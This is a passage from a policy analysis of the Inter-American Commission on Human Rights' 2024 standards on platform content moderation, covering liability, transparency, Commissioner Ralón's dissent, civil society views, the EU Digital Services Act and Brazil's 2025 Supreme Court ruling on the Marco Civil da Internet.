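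The Rapporteurship sets no time limit for notice or appeal, and does not say whether someone who took no part in the original decision must hear the appeal. It also does not say who can appeal if the woman is in custody. Benesch describes this problem at YouTube, which had removed more than 340,000 of the 1.7 million videos in the Syrian Archive, a collection documenting human rights abuses. Only the person who posted a video could appeal, and some of those people were in prison or dead.

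The Rapporteurship cites two models as good practice, though not as complete solutions. The first is Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings bind the company only in the cases the Board selects. Meta may decline the Board's wider recommendations. The second is community moderation on Wikipedia and Reddit, where users do much of the moderating. The Rapporteurship values this as a form of participation, but does not say whether a volunteer who deletes a post must give notice, hear an appeal and apply the three-part test.

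### What platforms should publish

Paragraph 295 lists fourteen transparency measures, two of which are nearly identical. An outsider could check several of them fairly easily. Platforms should publish:

- government requests for user data or the removal of content, with the reasons given
- advertising agreements with candidates and political parties
- outside evaluations of their moderation, and how they responded
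- reports on events such as elections and mass protests, covering contacts with state bodies, the moderation tools used and their effects

Other measures are less specific. The report says platforms should "engage in dialogue" with civil society and report on guidelines for ethical artificial intelligence, but a short meeting and a page of principles might satisfy both. It also says they should provide information in all languages, including Indigenous ones, which few if any companies could do if the text is taken literally. Paragraph 266 has a more reasonable standard, that the languages should match a platform's global reach.

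The most useful figures appear in footnotes, as suggestions from civil society. Observacom suggests that platforms report how many posts they removed or limited after government requests and how many they restored. The digital rights group Access Now suggests that they report the number of appeals and their results. These figures would show whether appeals change platforms' decisions. The Rapporteurship makes them optional, so a company can publish a long report without them.

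The report also asks platforms to disclose the criteria their algorithms use to moderate content, how these criteria affect visibility, and which of them users can control. Companies have long objected that detailed rules help people evade them. Benesch replies that people who stay just within the rules aren't breaking them, and that determined users can find the limits by trial and error anyway. This argument works for rules about speech but less well for spam, because a list of the signals a filter uses would help people keep sending spam despite the ban. Observacom suggests giving auditors full but confidential access to the algorithms, which would avoid much of this problem.

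### Impact assessments and children's rights

The Rapporteurship wants platforms to assess how their moderation affects human rights as early as possible and at regular intervals. If a platform finds a new risk, it may have to change how fast it moderates, which measures it uses or who decides. The United Nations principles are more specific about timing, calling for an assessment before a company enters a market, launches a product or changes a policy, and when social tensions rise. A platform that planned to change its ranking formula before an election would therefore need to assess the change first and consult the people it might affect. The IACHR report asks companies to disclose serious risks and their responses to them, but does not expressly require them to publish the full assessment.

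The passage on children is shorter and mostly repeats advice from UN agencies. It uses UNICEF's three categories of risk:

- harmful content, such as violent images or websites that encourage self-harm
- harmful contact, such as an adult approaching a child for sexual purposes
- a child's own conduct, when it contributes to either of these

The Rapporteurship also stresses that being online benefits children's education, identity and friendships, and wants states to prevent children's digital exclusion. Platforms should write their terms in language that children understand, protect children's data and give them easy ways to report problems.

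These are sensible minimum standards, but the passage sets no minimum age and does not cover age checks. It also gives no guidance on how platforms should rank content for children, which is surprising because its heading mentions curation.

### Seventeen recommendations, all to states

The report addresses all seventeen of its recommendations only to states, as its introduction indicates, although much of the chapter on content governance sets out what platforms should do.

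| Subject | Paragraph | What a state should do | Evidence that it has done so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public debate | 311 | Prevent public spokespersons from using platforms to mislead, stigmatize or discriminate in ways that harm people's rights | No clear measure |
| | 312 | Penalize people who use an official position to promote intolerance, discrimination or misinformation online | A law |
| | 313 | Require parties to have rules and procedures against disinformation, violence and discrimination by members | A law and party rules |
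| | 314 | Have authorities reasonably check facts before making public statements | No clear measure |
| | 315 | Provide an effective right of correction or reply | A working procedure |
| | 316 | Strengthen laws on electoral advertising, personal data and official advertising | New laws, though their content is open |
| | 317 | Adopt policies on public figures' hate speech and disinformation that respect the three-part test | Published policies |
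| Access and literacy | 318 | Develop and fund digital literacy programmes | Budgets and programmes |
| | 319 | Expand networks and respect net neutrality | Coverage figures and rules |
| | 320 | Promote the inclusion of groups in vulnerable situations | No clear measure |
| Content governance | 321 | Limit intermediary liability to stated exceptions | The text of the law |
| | 322 | Publish data on government removal requests, with the legal basis and the body responsible | Public records |
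| | 323 | Train judges on freedom of expression online | Training records |
| | 324 | Require platforms to apply the three-part test, give procedural guarantees, assess risks and handle complaints | A law and company practice |
| | 325 | Base platform regulation on human rights standards and discuss it widely beforehand | Drafts and consultation records |
| | 326 | Support independent evaluation of good practice | Support given, with no minimum |
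| | 327 | Build the technical capacity of public institutions | No clear measure |

Paragraph 322 is the easiest to check, and a government could act on it without waiting for companies. Paragraph 324 does not mention algorithms, but it matters most for automated moderation because it would turn the report's main demands on platforms into law. It does not specify who would enforce that law or what the penalties would be. It also says legislators should take account of platforms' "operating conditions", which could exempt a small forum from procedures designed for Facebook, or give a large company grounds to argue for fewer duties.

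Two other recommendations relate to AI indirectly. One is for digital literacy, which the report describes as including an understanding of AI, and the other is for data protection laws, which could limit the profiling behind personalized feeds. The specific demands about algorithms, such as disclosing their criteria and checking samples of their decisions, appear only in the body of the report. The recommendations also don't mention children, even in paragraph 320, which names women, older people, people with disabilities, Afrodescendants, LGBTI people, migrants and Indigenous peoples.

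## Who should decide what is removed, according to the report, its dissenter, civil society and companies

### Whether removal needs a judge

In paragraphs 208 and 209 of the IACHR report, the Rapporteurship supports making platforms liable for a user's post only if they ignore a court order to remove it. Platforms then don't have to monitor everything their users write. Strict liability, under which a platform is liable for unlawful posts even when it is not at fault, gives it a reason to watch users closely and delete too much. The Rapporteurship is also wary of notice and takedown, where a platform risks liability if it leaves a post up after a complaint.

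Paragraph 211 seems to partly reverse this. The Rapporteurship writes that insisting on a court order could keep unlawful speech online "under the pretext of guaranteeing freedom of expression". Platforms may therefore remove content without an order if it is manifestly illegal and violates human rights. The removal must be lawful, necessary, proportionate and open to review for abuse. Paragraph 212 limits such removals to exceptional cases in which unprotected speech, such as incitement to violence or child pornography, could cause immediate and serious harm.

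A footnote to paragraph 211 helps to explain the change of direction. It cites a September 2021 statement in which the Rapporteurship warned about a reform of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. President Jair Bolsonaro was then accusing platforms of censoring lawful speech, according to Direitos na Rede's *Concerning Draft Decree in Brazil threatens the Civil Rights Framework*, a joint statement by civil society groups. Members of Congress had proposed bills to stop platforms from removing posts that broke their policies. The government then issued a provisional measure, which has the force of law but lapses unless Congress approves it. The measure treated the removal of posts as an infringement and provided for fines (Internet Society, 2022).

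The Rapporteurship was apparently worried about this reform. If so, the passages deal with different questions, since paragraphs 208 and 209 are about when a platform should be liable for leaving a post up and paragraph 211 is about when it may take one down. But paragraph 224 cites the same 2021 statement to support *duties* to remove manifestly illegal content, and the danger of forbidding platforms to remove posts is a weak argument for requiring them to do so.

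The passages on liability are less consistent. Paragraph 231 gives two grounds for holding a platform liable: it specifically intervened in the content, or it refused to obey a court order that it was able to carry out. Paragraph 232 adds that a platform can be liable if it lacks adequate due diligence processes, or if it has them but, without adequate justification or in bad faith, declines to remove a post. The Rapporteurship reconciles these added grounds with the general rule by saying that failing to act may itself count as a "specific and unwarranted intervention". That is strained, since leaving a post alone is the opposite of intervening in it. Recommendation 321 is clearer because it lists a lack of due diligence as a separate exception, but it doesn't mention unjustified refusals. A law copied from the recommendation would therefore impose narrower liability than one copied from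 paragraph 232.

Paragraph 233 limits a platform's duty to taking reasonable and effective measures. The platform does not have to guarantee that no unlawful post stays online, and it is not liable merely because the authorities disagree with it about a post.

On this reading, a platform can sometimes remove a post without a judge's approval, but only a judge, or an authority with judicial functions, can hold it liable for leaving one up. Suppose a mayor in Peru complains about a post accusing him of taking bribes. The platform considers the complaint, leaves the post up and gives its reasons. If a judge later finds the post defamatory and orders its removal, and the platform obeys, the platform should owe the mayor nothing, although the post's author might. Now suppose another post urges people to burn down a named family's house that night. The platform may remove it at once. If it ignores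 the family's complaint without giving a reason, a court may later hold it liable.

### Ralón's dissent

Commissioner Ralón thanked the Rapporteurship for its work and limited his dissent to one point, the duty to remove manifestly illegal content and the liability for failing to do so. (He cites paragraph 218 for this, but the passages are in paragraphs 211, 224 and 232 of the published text.)

The dissenter starts from Article 13's list of legitimate aims for restricting speech and its bans on prior censorship and indirect restrictions. These rules apply to any medium a speaker chooses, so he sees no reason to relax them for social networks. Preventing falsehood is not among the listed aims, and he quotes the Rapporteurship's earlier view that deciding whether information is false is often very hard.

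Ralón acknowledges that the Rapporteurship did not propose a state body to moderate content, which he would have found "absolutely grotesque". He objects that it gives the task to companies, which he considers indirect censorship. He also finds the standard too vague because, while some posts are obviously illegal, most are open to debate, and people in a diverse society disagree about what violates human rights.

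Ralón also argues that when someone sues a platform for failing to remove a post, a state body will decide whether the post was manifestly illegal and whether the platform's justification was adequate. Companies will learn from these decisions what the state wants them to delete. He concludes that they would become the state's agents and that the censorship would in effect be direct. He also accuses the Rapporteurship of abandoning the position in its earlier internet standards that intermediaries should not be held responsible for what third parties say.

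Ralón is right that the position changed and that the Rapporteurship does not properly explain why. "Adequate justification" is also undefined, and a platform that cannot predict what a court will accept has a reason to delete content. But he does not discuss paragraph 233, which is meant to prevent the result he fears. The Rapporteurship also does not propose making platforms liable for false posts, and it warns in paragraph 207 that laws imposing such liability lead to private censorship. Ralón describes a duty to "prevent" or "correct" unlawful speech, whereas paragraph 232 refers to preventing and correcting violations of *freedom of expression*, which would include wrongful removals. His reading is understandable, because that wording is odd in a passage about failing to remove content, and the Rapporteurship does expect platforms to identify unprotected speech in paragraph 231.

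His concern about later court decisions is harder to answer, because it applies to any rule under which a court can later penalize a platform for leaving a post online. The Rapporteurship would have to reply that courts should judge the platform's procedures and reasons, even when they disagree with its conclusion.

### What civil society and companies wanted

Digital rights groups and the industry association ALAI set out their positions before June 2024, so they were not responding to the finished report. Several helped to shape it. R3D, Observacom and ALAI were on the committee that followed the drafting. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organization, and the Centre for Studies on Freedom of Expression (CELE) at the University of Palermo in Argentina sent contributions.

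Many digital rights groups want a judge to decide what is removed. The Manila Principles, which civil society organizations drafted in 2015, say that no one should require an intermediary to restrict content without a judicial order. The Rapporteurship cites them in paragraph 208. It cites an essay by the legal scholar Dawn Nunziato, in a book CELE published in 2012, for its statement that liability must respect due process.

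The case for requiring a court order depends largely on platforms' incentives. Suppose a post is worth $1 to a platform, and leaving it up would cost $1,000 in damages if a court found it unlawful. The platform saves money by deleting any post with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being unlawful, so it would delete a post that was 99.8 percent likely to be lawful. If the platform can wait for a court order without risking damages, it no longer has this reason to delete.

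A due diligence rule falls between the two. If courts assess how well a platform's whole system works, leaving up one doubtful post adds little to its risk. But if they look only at the unlawful posts the platform missed, it can protect itself by deleting more posts, including lawful ones. A good due diligence rule would therefore have to count wrongful removals too.

Other groups were more concerned about the power platforms already have. A court-order rule does not protect a user whose lawful post a company chooses to delete. Observacom's 2020 standards call for democratic regulation of large platforms, including the outside audits and published figures that the Rapporteurship took up. Derechos Digitales linked the deterioration of public debate to secrecy about the data and criteria platforms use to target content. The freedom of expression organization Article 19 proposed requiring platforms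 with market power to let other companies rank their users' feeds. Users could then choose who ranks their feed, but someone would still have to decide which posts to remove.

In a 2022 paper, ALAI accepted that there was a regulatory deficit but urged legislators not to rush, to hear everyone, and to learn from experience elsewhere. Companies that benefit from the current rules have an interest in delay, but the Rapporteurship quotes the passage to support its own complaint that many bills in the region are reactive and poorly debated.

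Delay also has drawbacks, as Brazil found. A platform regulation bill had been before Congress since 2020, but in 2024 the president of the Chamber of Deputies said it would be shelved. The Supreme Court then wrote interim rules itself.

### The Digital Services Act as a model

The Rapporteurship says countries in the Americas are experimenting with different models of regulation. It notes that some experts think European Union rules have already become global standards for companies, but it wants countries in the region to adapt foreign laws to the American Convention. It also summarizes criticism that the main alternative, Section 230 in the United States, has shielded companies from lawsuits over discriminatory advertising and made it harder to demand consistent moderation.

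Some rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) would transfer more easily than others. Its requirements for audits, risk assessments and transparency do not specify which posts a platform must remove. The Rapporteurship cites the DSA for three of its own transparency measures: reports on events such as elections, disclosure of outside evaluations, and periodic risk assessments.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly. A sufficiently clear notice from a user can establish that knowledge without a judge's ruling. The Rapporteurship might accept this for child sexual abuse material, but an accusation of defamation usually requires evidence and a hearing. The DSA also covers any content that is illegal under EU or national law, and some of those laws may forbid speech that the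 American Convention protects.

AlSur, the network with which R3D has written on moderation, raised a related concern in a 2021 paper that the Rapporteurship quotes. It found that European regulatory efforts were often imprecise about the most contentious content, such as disinformation and hate speech. A country with an independent regulator could adopt the DSA's procedures without much risk, but where the government controls the regulator, even a duty to assess "risks" could become a way to pressure platforms.

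### Brazil's Supreme Court rewrites the rule

Article 19 of the Marco Civil made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a specific court order. The main exception was for intimate images published without consent, which platforms had to remove once notified. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court declared Article 19 partly unconstitutional by 8 votes to 3, according to Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court modifies the Internet Civil Framework and expands platform liability*. The majority thought the court-order rule no longer did enough to stop disinformation and crime online.

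The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Relatório Especial sobre a Situação de Liberdade de Expressão no Brasil* (2025), which Vaca's office wrote after a visit to Brazil, describes the new rules. They were to apply until Congress passed a law.

| Content | Platform's position under the June 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Email, closed meetings and instant messages | Liable only after disobeying a court order |
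| Crimes against honour, such as defamation, on any service | Liable only after disobeying a court order |
| Other unlawful posts | Can be liable if it does not remove them after a private notice |
| Copies of posts that a court has already found unlawful | Must remove them |
| Advertisements, paid promotion and artificial distribution networks | Presumed liable without notice, unless it shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
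| Listed serious crimes | Must remove them immediately, but liable without notice only for a systemic failure |

The list of serious crimes has seven categories, including terrorism, human trafficking, anti-democratic acts and encouraging suicide or self-harm. It is broader than the earlier list in paragraph 212 of the IACHR report. For example, it covers incitement to discrimination, whereas paragraph 212 covers hatred only when it incites violence.

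The rule on serious crimes is nevertheless the closest to the Rapporteurship's approach, because it makes liability depend mainly on whether the platform took proper preventive measures. Under this rule, a platform can be liable for an isolated post only after a notice. The ordinary notice rule departs further from the 2024 standards, because a platform that considered a complaint carefully and left the post up for good reasons can still be liable if a court later disagrees.

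The Rapporteurship made a similar criticism in the Brazil report. It worried that platforms would have less reason to offer internal appeals, since restoring a post after an appeal could expose them to liability. Ralón had feared that the 2024 report would encourage states to impose more liability, but the Rapporteurship cited it repeatedly to argue for less, urging the Court to read its rules as general duties of diligence, not as liability for particular posts. It also recommended that platforms' duties vary with their size, after hearing criticism that the ruling did not distinguish between large and small ones.

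The ruling also gives platforms an incentive to delete posts. If a platform removes a post as a serious crime, the author can have it restored only by proving in court that it was lawful, and the platform owes no compensation even if the author wins. In the invented example, wrongly deleting a post would still cost the platform only $1. Paragraph 229 of the 2024 report, by contrast, says states should hold platforms liable for abusive restrictions. CELE had warned in April 2025, before the ruling, that ending platforms' immunity would create a strong incentive for preventive removal. The terms of the ruling make that prediction plausible.

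Some civil society groups also objected that a court case gave the public less say than legislation would have. The government replied that the Court had held public hearings and admitted many outside participants. One was ARTIGO 19 (2025), the Brazilian office of Article 19, which later published a technical note on the ruling's implications for freedom of expression. Its *Agenda Interamericana para a Liberdade de Expressão no Brasil* (2026) promotes implementing the Rapporteurship's Brazil report, so the 2024 standards can reach Brazilian debate indirectly.

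The Court has since revised the terms of its ruling. Civil society groups, companies and platforms filed nine requests for clarification (Coutinho, 2026, *No STF, Toffoli aponta ajustes em decisão sobre Marco Civil da Internet*). On 17 June 2026 the judges unanimously settled the requests and gave platforms 60 days to adapt (Coutinho, 2026, *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*). The ruling can apply to lawsuits already under way (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *STF aprova ajustes em tese sobre Marco Civil da Internet*).

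### When judges restrict too much

Requiring a judge's order protects users only if judges respect freedom of expression. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' report on Brazil describes how the Supreme Court suspended X nationwide in August 2024 after the company failed to comply with its orders. The Court also threatened to fine people 50,000 reais (about $9,250) a day for using virtual private networks to reach X. Critics told the Rapporteurship that this restricted people who had done nothing unlawful. X returned in October after paying its fines and reportedly complying with the orders.

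Some of the Court's removal orders to X had been confidential. In November 2024 another Brazilian court, the Superior Court of Justice, held that judges could order platforms to remove content worldwide, so a Brazilian judge could have a post removed in countries where it was lawful.

The Rapporteurship recommended that Brazilian courts notify both the platform and the user of any restriction, and explain why the content is illegal. Courts should restrict content without hearing either of them only in exceptional cases, and even then secrecy should not prevent the affected person from learning about the order.
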